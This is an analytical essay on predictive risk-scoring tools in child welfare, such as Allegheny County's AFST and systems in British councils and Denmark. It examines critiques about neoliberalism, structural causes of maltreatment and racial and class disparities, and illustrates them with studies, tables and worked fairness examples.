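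The argument about returns can also support a larger state. Heckman's work gives a finance minister a reason to spend more on small children now, and supporters of public nurseries can use it as easily as people who want to cut benefits. The danger is in judging programmes by their savings. If a programme makes children happier and safer but saves no money, a government that justified it as an investment has an excuse to close it.

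### Who carries the responsibility?

Responsibilisation means shifting responsibility for social risks from the state to the individual. Yeung's examples of these risks are illness, unemployment and poverty, which post-war welfare states treated as largely their own concern. Dencik and colleagues believe scoring systems encourage this shift because of what they measure. A model may include a child's absences from school but not cuts to the school's budget, or a parent's benefit claims but not the insecure work that led to them. Bristol's developers acknowledged that their system could count risk factors but not protective ones, such as support from a wider family.

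Yeung calls this mistake the "seeing is solving" fallacy, and doubts that data-driven government has to shift responsibility in this way. If a council finds that half its families with high risk scores live on one damp housing estate, it can send caseworkers to the parents or repair the homes.

Her objection is logically correct, but Dencik and colleagues can reply that some responses are much more likely than others. A report that lists a mother's missed appointments and her son's truancy goes to a social worker, who can visit the mother but has no power over the landlord. The housing department may never see the report. So the shift of responsibility depends less on the statistics than on who receives the result and what that person is allowed to spend.

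Responsibilisation and preemption are also in tension, though critics often mention them together. In Yeung's account, responsibilisation works by aligning people's ability to govern themselves with what the authorities want. This requires people to know what the authorities expect. In *Automating Surveillance* (2019), Andrejevic argues that automated monitoring no longer depends on people knowing they are being watched and adjusting their behaviour. Hackney's system fits his description. The council told families nothing beyond a general notice on its website because it feared that more openness would undermine its interventions. A mother who doesn't know she has a risk profile can't try to improve it. In her case, the state was taking on more of the management of risk, secretly and perhaps wrongly.

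Preemptive risk management can still lead to responsibilisation later, when a caseworker gives the mother a list of things to change. Errors in the records can also burden her. Yeung recounts how an insurer refused to cover medicines and surgery for Virginia Eubanks and her partner because their digital record lacked a start date. The company had probably made the mistake, but Eubanks had to trace it. This kind of responsibilisation comes from treating records as correct by default, and a public agency can avoid it by assuming that its own records may be wrong.

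### Private firms inside the state

Of the four complaints, the one about private firms comes closest to Dean's definition and is the easiest to check. Dencik and colleagues identified 53 British councils that used predictive analytics, and found that a few companies had become prominent suppliers. The figure is weak evidence about child protection, because the list includes traffic software, marketing profiles and many systems for checking benefit claims. But some companies work in several of these areas. Xantura, which supplied Hackney's child welfare system, also sold councils software that rates benefit claims by risk of fraud or error.

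The arrangements in Hackney give critics good reason for concern. The consultancy Ernst & Young, Xantura's partner, helped fund the pilot and had an interest in future sales. Hackney also cited the company's commercial interests as a reason for not releasing details of the system to the people whose data it used. Redden and colleagues got the most information about the systems that Bristol and Manchester had built or adapted themselves. Dencik and colleagues add that councils that rely on outside expertise invest less in their own, which makes it harder to leave a supplier.

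Bristol built its own system to avoid these problems. Its staff wanted "complete control over everything", including future maintenance costs, and did not want colleagues to use a model whose workings they could not see. Manchester bought IBM's software off the shelf and did not share data with the company under any agreement.

The comparison also shows that a government can have private involvement without prediction, or the reverse, although three councils are too few to establish a pattern. Bristol had no outside supplier but went furthest in scoring people, giving a score to every young person in the city. Manchester used a commercial product and made no family-level predictions. A critic of scoring would therefore find Bristol the worst of the three, even though a critic of private involvement would have no supplier to object to there.

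### Scores in a generous welfare state

Danish social services are universal and free, and the country has a long tradition of voluntary help for families. Ratner and Elmholdt studied two attempts to predict maltreatment there, one by the municipality of Gladsaxe and one by university researchers. If risk scoring were a product of neoliberal government, we would expect less interest in it where the welfare state is strong.

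Gladsaxe began its project in 2016. Staff were frustrated that they often did nothing for a child until a teacher or doctor reported a concern, which might not happen until the child was eight. The project manager said there had often been earlier signs, such as missed dental appointments, a divorce or a parent's mental illness. The planned model would combine 44 possible indicators from nine sources to assess all families with children, if possible from birth or even earlier. A social worker would contact the families it flagged and offer help, which they could refuse. To link the records, Gladsaxe needed an exemption from data protection law, which the government refused after a national controversy in the media.

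The university project began in 2017 and was much closer to the AFST. Its model scored children from 1 to 10 after someone reported a concern, when a caseworker has 24 hours to judge how urgent the case is. The researchers trained it on 195,639 reports about 102,309 children, and used only information caseworkers could already look up. One social work researcher described unaided assessment at this stage as "guesswork". After a public dispute about whether the model was legal, the team decided in June 2022 to test it only on artificial cases.

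Ratner and Elmholdt conclude that the two projects were based on different ideas of risk. The university model was meant to reduce uncertainty about a concern someone had already raised, whereas Gladsaxe wanted to act before there were any symptoms. Only Gladsaxe's approach is preemption in the full sense. New Zealand's plan for newborns and Bristol's scores for every young person resemble Gladsaxe, while the AFST, which scores a family only after a call, resembles the university project. Critics who call all of these tools preemptive overlook the difference between deciding which calls to take most seriously and searching a whole population for parents who may later mistreat their children.

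The Danish cases count against the idea that only a shrinking state would want such tools. Part of the pressure came from a 112 percent rise in reports about children between 2014 and 2019. But neither model was used on a real family, so we don't know whether a generous welfare state would have offered families more help in response to the scores.

A critic could reply that Denmark is becoming more neoliberal too, since Ratner and Elmholdt cite research describing a slow shift there from voluntary measures towards more intervention. That shift may be real, but more intervention in families is not the same as more competition or a smaller state. And if ranking families by risk is enough to make a government neoliberal, the word becomes another name for risk scoring, and no country could serve as a counterexample.

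### Can targeting be egalitarian?

People who care about equality have their own reasons to direct help to those who need it most. The philosopher Derek Parfit's "priority view", for example, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. On this view, if a council has one place left on a good programme, the place should go to the child in the worst situation rather than the one whose parents are best at filling in forms. A risk score could serve that aim if it finds children nobody is speaking up for.

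However, the child most likely to be removed is not necessarily the worst off, or the one who would benefit most from help. A family may also experience the "benefit" as a threat. Parfit's argument applies badly to investigations, although it applies well to nursery places.

Other people who care about equality object to targeting itself, much as Nevil Pierse did when he reviewed New Zealand's plan. Services open to everyone also carry less stigma, because seeing a mother at a clinic that everyone uses reveals nothing about her. People on both sides of this disagreement want the state to do more, so support for targeting is poor evidence that someone is a neoliberal.

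### Evidence that would settle it

Any kind of government might use a rationing tool, so critics would need evidence about the policy around a tool to show that it is neoliberal. Some of that evidence would not be hard to collect.

According to Xantura's website, its system sent workers monthly reports on the 20 families in most urgent need. A list of fixed length suits a team with a fixed number of staff, but it doesn't grow when more families need help. If the council also published how many families below the cutoff needed help and got none, campaigners could use that figure in the next budget debate. Reporting only on the 20 would hide the shortage. Allegheny's cutoffs don't fix the number of high scores, so there can be more in a bad week than in a good one.

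Spending records would show where any savings went. A council that uses better targeting to help more families with the same money is rationing. If a council instead cuts the budget again because the software has made the service "smarter", Redden and colleagues' charge that the tool legitimises a smaller state becomes much more convincing. Researchers could also check whether the councils with the deepest cuts adopted predictive tools more often, as they should have if austerity drives adoption. Dencik and colleagues' list cannot be used to test this, because only 328 of their 423 requests had been answered and local authorities did not agree on what counts as data analytics.

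How a programme is funded also matters. Troubled Families made funding depend on finding families with the right combination of problems and showing that they had improved, a financial incentive of the kind New Public Management favoured. This incentive did not depend on digital records. An early independent review found no evidence that the programme had made a significant impact. Early findings on the second phase were better for children in care and criminal convictions, but showed mixed results or no change in employment, health and school attendance.

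The most direct evidence would be a record of how agencies respond to families with high scores. If an agency can respond to the same score by paying rent, offering a nursery place or opening an investigation, its choices over a few hundred cases would show more about its politics than the model's list of variables would.

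## Do risk scores draw attention away from structural causes?

A risk score could turn an agency's attention from poverty to parents even with no market or private company involved. This is the critics' central complaint, and it combines several claims that need separate evidence:

- Much maltreatment has structural causes, such as low income, poor housing, discrimination and missing services.
- Risk models record these conditions poorly, or record them as traits of the family.
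- Agencies act on what the score shows.
- Effort therefore moves from changing conditions to changing parents.

The conclusion depends on all of the claims before it. For example, if nobody used the score, it would hardly matter what the score left out.

### How much maltreatment has structural causes?

*Exploring Anti-Black Racism and Classism in Child Welfare Worker Decision-Making* (Beltrano, 2026) notes that callers may report effects of a low income, such as running out of food, as neglect. Hospital records also link poverty to maltreatment, and they do not depend on a caller's idea of neglect. In a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in Colorado, Grimon and Mills gave hotline teams access to a risk score for some families but not others. They also built an index of hospital visits for injuries and other conditions that often accompany maltreatment. Among the children whose teams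 had no score, those from families on food stamps were 0.11 standard deviations higher on the index than the rest. The difference is modest, and poorer children may visit emergency departments more often for other reasons. Trials of income support can better show whether poverty causes the harm.

In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) found that across 121 counties in eight states, a county poverty rate three percentage points lower was associated with about 1 percent fewer confirmed cases of maltreatment among investigated children. This estimate leaves out any effect of poverty on which children are investigated, which may be larger. The evidence therefore supports the claim that structural conditions matter well, but does not establish that they explain most maltreatment.

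### Do the models record hardship?

The AFST has a few inputs that reflect poverty, and some models' scores depend strongly on it. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes how the organisation Eticas audited a model that scores children every month. A child's score rose as the parents' education and the municipality's income fell, which confirmed the auditors' fear that the model would work as a "poverty detector".

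Critics therefore accuse the models both of overlooking poverty and of detecting it. Both complaints can be true, because a model can use data about hardship and present the result as a child's personal risk. The model factors a town's average income into each child's score, even though that average is not a trait of any one family. A caseworker who sees only the score can't tell how much of it is due to the town.

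The questions on paper forms are mostly about the family. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* gives examples from the Structured Decision Making risk assessment, such as whether the family has been involved with child welfare before and whether the main caretaker has a substance use problem.

A risk form may fail to record a family's money problems even when it includes a question about them. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) examined the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a checklist on which investigators rate risk factors from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk). More than 30 states adopted it, and developers later built parts of it into algorithms. The researchers used 2,000 Washington State cases for which an earlier project had converted caseworkers' written notes into numerical codes. They looked for cases where the notes clearly described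 a problem but the form showed "No Risk" for it.

| Problem described in the notes | Share of those cases rated "No Risk" on the form |
|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% |
| Economic stress or hardship | 27.2% |
| Medical evidence of sexual abuse | 25.0% |
| No basic resources | 22.6% |
| Child's negative emotional condition | 17.8% |
| Child's difficult behaviour | 13.2% |
| Caregiver doesn't recognise the problem | 13.1% |
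| Medical evidence of physical injury | 9.5% |
| Medical evidence of medical neglect | 3.7% |
| Child unable to protect themselves | 2.3% |

All three material problems are near the top, which fits the critique. However, sexual abuse is also near the top, and the form registered hardship in about three-quarters of the cases where the notes mentioned it. The percentages are also not error rates, because the same caseworker normally wrote the notes and filled in the form. A worker might record that a family had no food in the house and then rate the risk as zero because a grandmother had stepped in.

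Saxena and colleagues also fitted a regression to find which ratings best predicted the form's overall risk rating. The parent's "cooperation with agency" had one of the clearest effects. Each step towards worse cooperation multiplied the odds of a higher overall risk rating by about 1.5. The cooperation rating measures how a parent responds to the agency, not whether the agency's help works. If a mother skips a parenting class because it clashes with her shift at work, her caseworker may record the scheduling conflict as a lack of cooperation on her part.

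The ratings for income and employment are not among the significant predictors, but they were highly correlated with one that is, the rating for the caretaker's stress. When several ratings overlap, a selection procedure often keeps one and drops the others, so a shortage of money may have counted toward the verdict as the caretaker's stress. The researchers did not test this, but it would mean that a family's economic condition was recorded as a trait of the caretaker.

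These results come from an old paper form. They apply to a newer model to the extent that it uses the same kind of ratings, but the known inputs of the AFST are mostly events, such as earlier referrals and time in jail.

### Do family assessments predict what happens?

Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, go further and ask whether such assessments predict anything useful. They studied 277 families who had left the care of an agency in the Midwest between 2018 and 2022. The agency used two assessments. In one, parents rate their own attitudes to parenting, and in the other, caseworkers rate how the family functions, including its surroundings. The researchers trained 14 models to predict whether a child would return to their parents, using the assessments, topics that software had found in the casenotes, or both.

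The best model that used only assessment scores was 86.4 percent accurate, but more than 80 percent of all the families were reunited. The published rates imply that the test included 44 families, of whom 38 were reunited, so a model that predicted reunification for everyone would have been just as accurate. The assessment-score model identified one of the six families who were not reunited. The best model that used only the casenotes identified five out of 14, but its overall accuracy was lower, at 70.2 percent.

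Moon and colleagues have too little evidence for their conclusion that researchers should move beyond predictive algorithms in child welfare. Their first model's success rate would have doubled if it had identified one more family. The parenting questionnaires they used also have little in common with linked records on jail, treatment and earlier reports, and predicting reunification after months of services is a different task from screening a phone call. The study does give agencies a reason not to build a model from such questionnaires.

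The notes reveal more about structural causes. They show caseworkers finding stoves and fridges for parents and putting them in touch with employment training centres. In one, a caseworker tells a parent who has not kept a job for more than a month how important stable work is, and what could happen if she doesn't find it. Caseworkers can treat a problem with work as a parent's personal responsibility even when they aren't using an algorithm.

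### Risks that the agency creates

A model designed to detect danger in the family may also miss danger that comes from the agency. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,391 notes about 462 families, written mostly between 2019 and 2021 by a team that helps parents get their children back. The researchers used a topic model, software that groups words that tend to occur together. They steered it with words chosen in advance, such as "rent", "job" and "insurance" for what they called systemic factors, and obtained 19 topics. Then they read typical notes for each topic and worked out how the topics were related.

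Drug and alcohol misuse, together with mental illness, was the most prominent topic. The researchers also tracked the topics over time in families with more than 40 agency contacts. Caseworkers could often deal with a passing crisis but could do little about lasting problems with housing and work.

The agency's procedures made some of these problems worse. Parents had to attend classes, therapy and supervised visits while trying to keep a full-time job. One couple missed visits with their son because they were looking for stable housing and work, which they thought the judge would also want. Missed visits can delay a child's return, and the delay counts towards the federal deadline of 15 months in foster care. A programme director said the state used to require all parents to complete the same services, whatever their problems.

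In another case, a mother told her caseworker about a suspected rodent infestation that her landlord was slow to deal with. The caseworker called the landlord, but also carried out a home safety assessment, which put the new risk permanently on the family's file. A model that later used that file could count the infestation as a hazard in the mother's home, with nothing to show that the landlord had caused the delay.

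These examples are good evidence that an agency can add to a family's difficulties and that its staff may attribute those difficulties to the parents in its records, but they don't show how often this happens. The researchers chose the words that guided the software, so it was bound to find talk of rent and jobs, and caseworkers may leave their own mistakes out of their notes. Saxena and colleagues also repeat earlier critics' claim that risk models draw attention away from structural issues, but they don't test it. If anything, their material counts against a simple version of the claim, because caseworkers at this agency had to complete several kinds of risk assessment and still wrote about rent, called landlords and helped parents with job applications.

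### A rent rise that a ranking cannot show

Even when a model accounts for hardship, the way an agency uses the score can hide it. Suppose three families have a 10, 20 and 40 percent risk that a child will enter care within two years, and then a jump in rents doubles the odds for all three. The first family's odds go from 10/90 to 20/90, which raises its risk from 10 percent to 20/110, or about 18 percent.

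| Family | Risk before | Odds before | Odds after | Risk after | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 18% | Third |
| B | 20% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 33% | Second |
| C | 40% | 0.67 | 1.33 | 57% | First |

All three families are in more danger, but their order is the same. In a logistic regression like the AFST's, doubling every family's odds can't change the order, because it adds the same amount (about 0.69) to each family's sum. An agency that visits the top-ranked family will therefore visit family C in both years, although the expected number of removals has risen from 700 to about 1,087 per thousand such groups of three.

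A fixed threshold can reveal the rise if it is set at the right level. If the agency flags every family with a risk above 30 percent, it flags only C before the rent increase but both B and C afterwards. With a threshold of 60 percent, it would flag nobody in either year.

The model's inputs also have to change when rents do. Otherwise the model will keep predicting 10, 20 and 40 percent, and no threshold will help. The agency could still discover the problem by comparing its predictions with the number of children who enter care, but it might have to wait two years for the full count.

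Allegheny's fixed cutoffs would therefore reveal a general rise in predicted risk, which Xantura's list of 20 families would not. But even in Allegheny, the director would learn only that more families were at high risk, not that higher rents were the reason. The software would also set more cases to "screen in" by default, which would lead to more investigations of parents.

Rankings reflect hardship that affects families unequally if the inputs record it. Suppose the rent increase triples the odds for B but does not affect C, who owns a home. B's risk then rises to 43 percent, and B ranks above C. A ranking hides only hardship that all the families share, but a shortage of affordable housing or treatment places can affect nearly every family reported to a hotline.

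### Do agencies act on what the score shows?

Because Allegheny has a default for high scores, the scores probably affect decisions there. Elsewhere, workers have often stuck with their own judgment. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports, some with a risk score. It found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

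The screen showed a score from 1 to 20 and the predicted percentage of children with each score who would enter care. The teams discussed only the score. When they disagreed with it, they often said that the tool lacked context, and they relied on their own sense of what is reasonable for parents facing hardship. In one neglect case with a score of 19, a caseworker pointed out that the boy was not malnourished and had soap, even if only in small pieces, and the team screened the report out. The tool was new and the workers knew that researchers were recording them, so they may have been more careful than usual.

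Supervisors in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, did respond to the scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. When supervisors had the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Agencies therefore act on the score in some places but largely do not in others, where whatever the score leaves out can do little harm.

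### Has attention or money moved?

No study has measured whether using a risk score shifts an agency's attention or money from structural conditions to parents. Critics have inferred this shift from the design of the tools and from what agencies write about families. A few studies have measured something similar.

Grimon and Mills compared the notes that hotline teams wrote with and without access to a score. With a score, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time and urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The result for siblings and custody narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Grimon and Mills think the tool saved workers the effort of looking up a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed.

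The trial did measure a shift of attention, but neither word list includes terms about housing, income or poverty. Mentions of eviction could have become more or less common without affecting the results. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry shows that the researchers were particularly interested in whether workers would pay more attention to the severity of the current allegation. Someone with access to the same notes could count words such as "rent", "eviction" and "heating" in the two groups. Because the trial randomly chose which families' teams could see a score, this would be a fair and inexpensive test of the critique at the hotline.

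The evidence on services is mixed. Moon and colleagues repeat earlier critics' worry that focusing on the people "most in need" takes resources away from families who need only brief help. The Colorado trial found no increase in services overall. Workers with a score seemed to open slightly more prevention cases for children with low scores and fewer for those with high scores, the opposite of what the critics feared. In Northampton, services increased for the children at highest risk and changed little for the others. But counting services can't settle whether scores draw attention away from structural causes unless the count separates help with the rent from parenting classes.

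In Britain, *Red flags!*, a study of parents' views, says that governments have cut welfare funding and services "to invest instead" in data-led ways of monitoring and targeting families. Governments have done both, but the study does not trace any money from one to the other. Researchers could look for such a shift by comparing how spending on housing help changes after councils or counties adopt a tool with how it changes over the same years in similar places without one.

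### Three replies to the argument

Defenders can reply that risk scores didn't draw attention away from structural causes, because child protection focused on individual cases long before it had algorithms. Hotline reports, investigations and court orders all concern particular families, and the casenotes from the Midwest show that workers had little power over housing or wages.

This is a strong answer to the claim that scores have changed what happens at the hotline. It is a weaker answer to the worry that scores make an old habit harder to give up, by letting politicians fund a better way of choosing families and feel that they are dealing with the problem. That may be happening, but nobody has tested whether governments would otherwise have adopted different policies.

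Another reply is that a predictor implies neither cause nor blame. The AFST uses births paid for by Medicaid because they correlate with later removals, and its developers need not believe that public insurance harms children. This is correct as a description of the statistics, but it is less convincing for a rating such as "cooperation with agency", which already contains a judgment of the parent. Caseworkers may also overlook the distinction between prediction and blame. One in Douglas County explained a high score by saying "there's a lot of risk factors", which could easily sound like a description of a bad home.

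Accepting the reply also means conceding a point to the critics. If a score doesn't identify causes, an agency can't use it to learn whether a family needs money, drug treatment or protection from a violent partner. The agency has to find that out another way, usually by sending an investigator to question the parents.

Finally, defenders can argue that family records can also reveal needs that many families share. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) used 37,201 casenotes about 583 families at a child welfare agency in Toronto. A language model rated how far each family had strayed from its service goals, and the researchers compared the inner city with the outer districts. They treated the differences as a sign of structural gaps between the two areas, though teams in different offices may also write their notes differently. Still, the comparison draws attention to places, using the same kind of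 notes that others use to judge parents.

British councils can also buy Low Income Family Trackers, which *Red flags!* describes as databases that combine extensive information on poor households. A council could use one to find families who need money or to decide whom to investigate. Parents cannot easily tell which, and the same study found that some avoid services they think will link and profile their data. If the families in most need stay away, the records will wrongly show them as having the least need.

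## Do the tools widen or narrow racial and class disparities?

Families who depend on public services usually can't stay out of an agency's records the way some other families can. A model fitted to those records may therefore give poor families higher risk scores even when their children are just as safe as others. In Allegheny County, such an error would also disproportionately affect Black families. Black people make up 13.5 percent of the population, but about half of the reports to the hotline involve a Black child, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues.

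### How disparity enters a score

For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 of the county's hotline workers and supervisors. Nine thought the AFST scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public agencies, and too low if they had little. One caseworker pointed out that people with private insurance "go to private therapists", whose notes don't reach the county. The county had already responded to this complaint in its documentation, saying that for 45 percent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families without benefits. Version 2 dropped the benefit records. But as one supervisor noted, poor families may still score higher because of other records that often go with poverty, such as public mental health care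 or a criminal case.

Reporting is another source of disparity. One caseworker reviewed the case of a 15-year-old boy who had not seen a dentist for five years and needed nine root canals. The caseworker believed the dentist had never reported the family because the boy was white. That is one person's guess, but there is better evidence that files reflect who gets reported as well as who suffers abuse. Emily Keddell's *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (2019) cites a study of young people in detention in which 86 percent of white youths and 83 percent of African American youths said they had suffered abuse, but only 12 percent of the white youths had a court record of it, compared with 19 percent of the African American youths. Young people in detention are not typical, but a model that counted such records would rate the African American youths as riskier despite the similar rates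 of abuse they described.

Models can also use facts that cannot be changed, which the ACLU's auditors say leaves families "marked in perpetuity". The AFST, for example, uses birth certificates, and a mother who smoked before her pregnancy cannot change that ten years later. A GroupLens blog post (2022) quotes a hotline worker who thought a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Old facts can help predict removal, but they count most against groups that police and agencies watched most closely in the past. By 2023, similar worries about the AFST had drawn scrutiny from the US Justice Department (Fortune, 2023).

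Still, part of the racial gap in scores reflects real differences in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that poverty causes some maltreatment, and studies in which racial gaps in reports and foster care shrank or reversed once researchers accounted for income. They also cite a Michigan study that found discrimination, with calls about Black children 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. A model trained on removals will pick up both real differences in danger and discrimination.

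### The score alone against the workers

Cheng and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the AFST had made the decisions by itself. They used the scores of children in reports from August 2016 to May 2018, leaving out cases where staff had no choice. Their hypothetical rule was to investigate every child with a score of 15 or more, the range the county then labelled high risk. It would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who saw the scores but made their own decisions, screened in 61.8 percent of Black children and 52.8 percent of white children, a gap of nine points.

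Workers narrowed the gap compared with the rule partly by sparing Black families, but more than half of the narrowing came from extra investigations of white families. Workers did not investigate 22.3 percent of all Black children and 17.6 percent of all white children when the rule would have. They investigated 13.1 percent of all Black children and 19.5 percent of all white children when the rule would not have. (The article prints 29.5 percent for the last figure, but its totals give 19.5.)

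Most of the workers didn't set out to reduce disparities. A supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Some discounted scores that seemed to reflect a family's history with agencies instead of the present allegation. In one case the AFST gave a score of 20 to a family that had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. The caseworker wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody and a home visit would serve no purpose. Five caseworkers considered race, but only to allow for bias in who gets reported.

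In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that their study used the wrong files to define the set of reports, the wrong variable to exclude families with open cases, and an identifier that sometimes gave one child several numbers. The county then supplied new data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran everything in an *Extended Analysis*, and the main result held.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
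|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the AFST | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the AFST | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone, at 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The first analysis also found that the score alone was more accurate than the workers (51.0 against 46.5 percent of decisions), but with the county's data it was slightly less accurate (48.4 against 50.4 percent). The researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was better. Cleaning the data differently was enough to reverse the result, which is a good reason to be wary of small differences in accuracy cited by either side.

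County officials also called the research "hypothetical" and said that social workers can always override the tool, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) shows that in the tool's first two years, staff followed the default for only 61 percent of the reports it marked for automatic investigation. The size of the racial gap also depends on the threshold. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that 15 produces the second-largest gap of any threshold from 10 to 20, though the scores produced a larger gap than the workers' decisions at every threshold in that range. If the rule had covered only the children whom the county's own policy marked for mandatory investigation, the rerun's figures show that it would have covered 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent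 of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

The objection is correct, and it limits what the study can be used for. The study shows what an agency would risk if it later cut its hotline staff and let the software decide, but it does not show that the AFST made Allegheny's decisions more unequal.

### Design choices that act as policy

In the ACLU's audit, Gerchick and colleagues examine how the design produces such gaps. They argue that developers make policy when they settle questions that look technical. In a footnote about Version 1, the developers described the cutoff for keeping an input as "rather arbitrary" and the result of "trial and error". No elected official voted on the cutoff, though a slightly different one could have changed whether a parent's psychiatric diagnosis counted towards an investigation.

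The auditors' clearest example is the rule that gives a household the highest score of any of its children, which they call "risky by association". Under this rule, 33 percent of Black households count as high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. The county could have shown screeners a separate score for each child, or only the score of the child the caller was worried about, without changing the model. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that reports involving Black children tend to name more children. Because the rule raises scores most in large families, it probably widens the racial gap even where no single child is at greater risk.

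The auditors also object to the county's aim of using "as much information as possible", because jail and behavioural health records come from systems with disparities of their own. They asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published. Every tool needs some cutoff and some way of presenting scores, and screeners without a tool also weigh old records, by unwritten rules. But that doesn't answer the complaint about who makes these choices. The audit shows that the household rule affects Black families more, and the county could have put that choice to the public before the launch.

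### Before and after the launch

Keddell discusses the first of the county's commissioned evaluations, from 2019, which compared how often investigations led the agency to open a case before and after the AFST. The share rose from 39 to 46 percent for white children and stayed at 47 percent for Black children. The gap nearly closed, but only because investigations of white families became better targeted. Keddell adds that a caseworker's decision to open a case may be biased, so it is a poor test of whether the tool is biased.

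The second, Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023), reports smaller racial differences in outcomes and "suggestive evidence" that the difference in removals disappeared. The regressions, which Allegheny County (2024) reports in full, cover the 17 months after the tool was fully in place. The county credits the AFST together with "surrounding policy and practice changes", so the result can't be attributed to the score alone.

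Rittenhouse and colleagues published the latest version of their own evaluation in July 2026. They used 79,725 reports from 2010 to September 2019 in which staff could choose whether to investigate, and counted a report as Black if it named at least one Black child. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change for one group from the change for the other:

effect on the gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

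| Outcome | Gap before the AFST | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in, all reports | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Screened in, similar reports with the same score | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Screened in, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | −6.0 points |
| A child removed within three months | 3.5 points | −1.7 points |

This calculation assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool, but something else could have changed it, such as a drug crisis that mainly hit white families. For removals, the researchers added a comparison with reports of abuse, which the county must investigate regardless of the tool's score. The racial gap in removals after those reports hardly changed. That makes another explanation less likely, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 3.5 points to no change.

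It is clearer that the screening gap fell than by how much. The same formula gives a fall of only 0.7 points when applied to the figures from Stapleton and colleagues' rerun, which used counts of children instead of reports and data starting in 2015 instead of 2010. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the gap across all reports dropped sharply when the AFST was introduced and then partly widened again, though the fall lasted among reports with the highest scores.

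Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the AFST and still work with the county. Almost all of the study's data from after the launch come from the years of Versions 1 and 2. The three researchers acknowledge that disparities remained after the launch, that a screening tool can't affect who gets reported, and that other places shouldn't expect the same results, especially if their tool has no default for high scores.

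The randomised trial in Colorado avoids some of these problems. Grimon and Mills found that teams with the tool investigated low-scoring Black children much less often than teams without it did, and about as often as they investigated other low-scoring children. But only 4 percent of the children in the trial, or fewer than 200, were Black, so the result is tentative.

### Why the studies can all be right

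Cheng and colleagues compare the score with workers' decisions, while the evaluations compare decisions made with the score to decisions made without it. The score can have larger disparities than workers' decisions and still reduce the disparities in those decisions.

A default to investigate high-scoring households can narrow the racial gap in investigation rates even when it applies to Black households far more often. Suppose that 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of others are high risk, as in the ACLU's figures. In this invented case, workers investigate 70 percent of high-risk Black households and 60 percent of other high-risk households before the tool, and the default raises both rates to 80 percent. The investigation rate rises by 3.3 points for all Black households (33 percent of 10) and by 4 points for all others (20 percent of 20), so the overall gap narrows by 0.7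 points.

The result depends on how unequal the workers' decisions were before the default. If they had already been investigating 65 percent of the other high-risk households, the default would add only 3 percentage points to that rate, and the gap would widen. An agency with more even-handed staff than Allegheny's could therefore install the same tool and end up with a larger disparity.

In the example, the gap narrows because the agency investigates more families of both groups, and something similar seems to have happened in Allegheny. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted the screened-out reports that were followed by a removal within six months. The number fell by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children, which suggests that the tool mainly added high-risk white families to those investigated. Among reports with the highest scores, investigations that were not followed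 by a removal became more common for both groups. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the extra investigations are justified because missing a case of severe maltreatment harms a child so much. Someone who regards most investigations as harmful would see little progress in spreading them more evenly.

From the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have led to more surveillance of Hispanic and low-income children than workers using it did. This is some of the best evidence on class, which researchers have studied far less than race. It suggests that human discretion protects poor families from part of the bias in their records, but it doesn't show whether the AFST has widened or narrowed the gap between poor and better-off families in Allegheny.

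### Two measures of fairness

"Fair" has several statistical meanings. A tool satisfies statistical parity if it flags the same share of each group. It satisfies equalised odds if it flags endangered children at the same rate in each group, and safe children at the same rate in each group.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children in danger | 40 | 20 |
| Of those, flagged | 30 (75%) | 15 (75%) |
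| Children who are safe | 60 | 80 |
| Of those, flagged | 15 (25%) | 20 (25%) |
| All flagged | 45 | 35 |

The tool meets equalised odds but not statistical parity, since it flags 45 children in one group and 35 in the other. It could satisfy both measures here only by flagging safe and endangered children at the same rate, which would make it useless. If it flags a share t of endangered children and a share f of safe ones in both groups, parity requires 0.4t + 0.6f = 0.2t + 0.8f, which is true only when t equals f.

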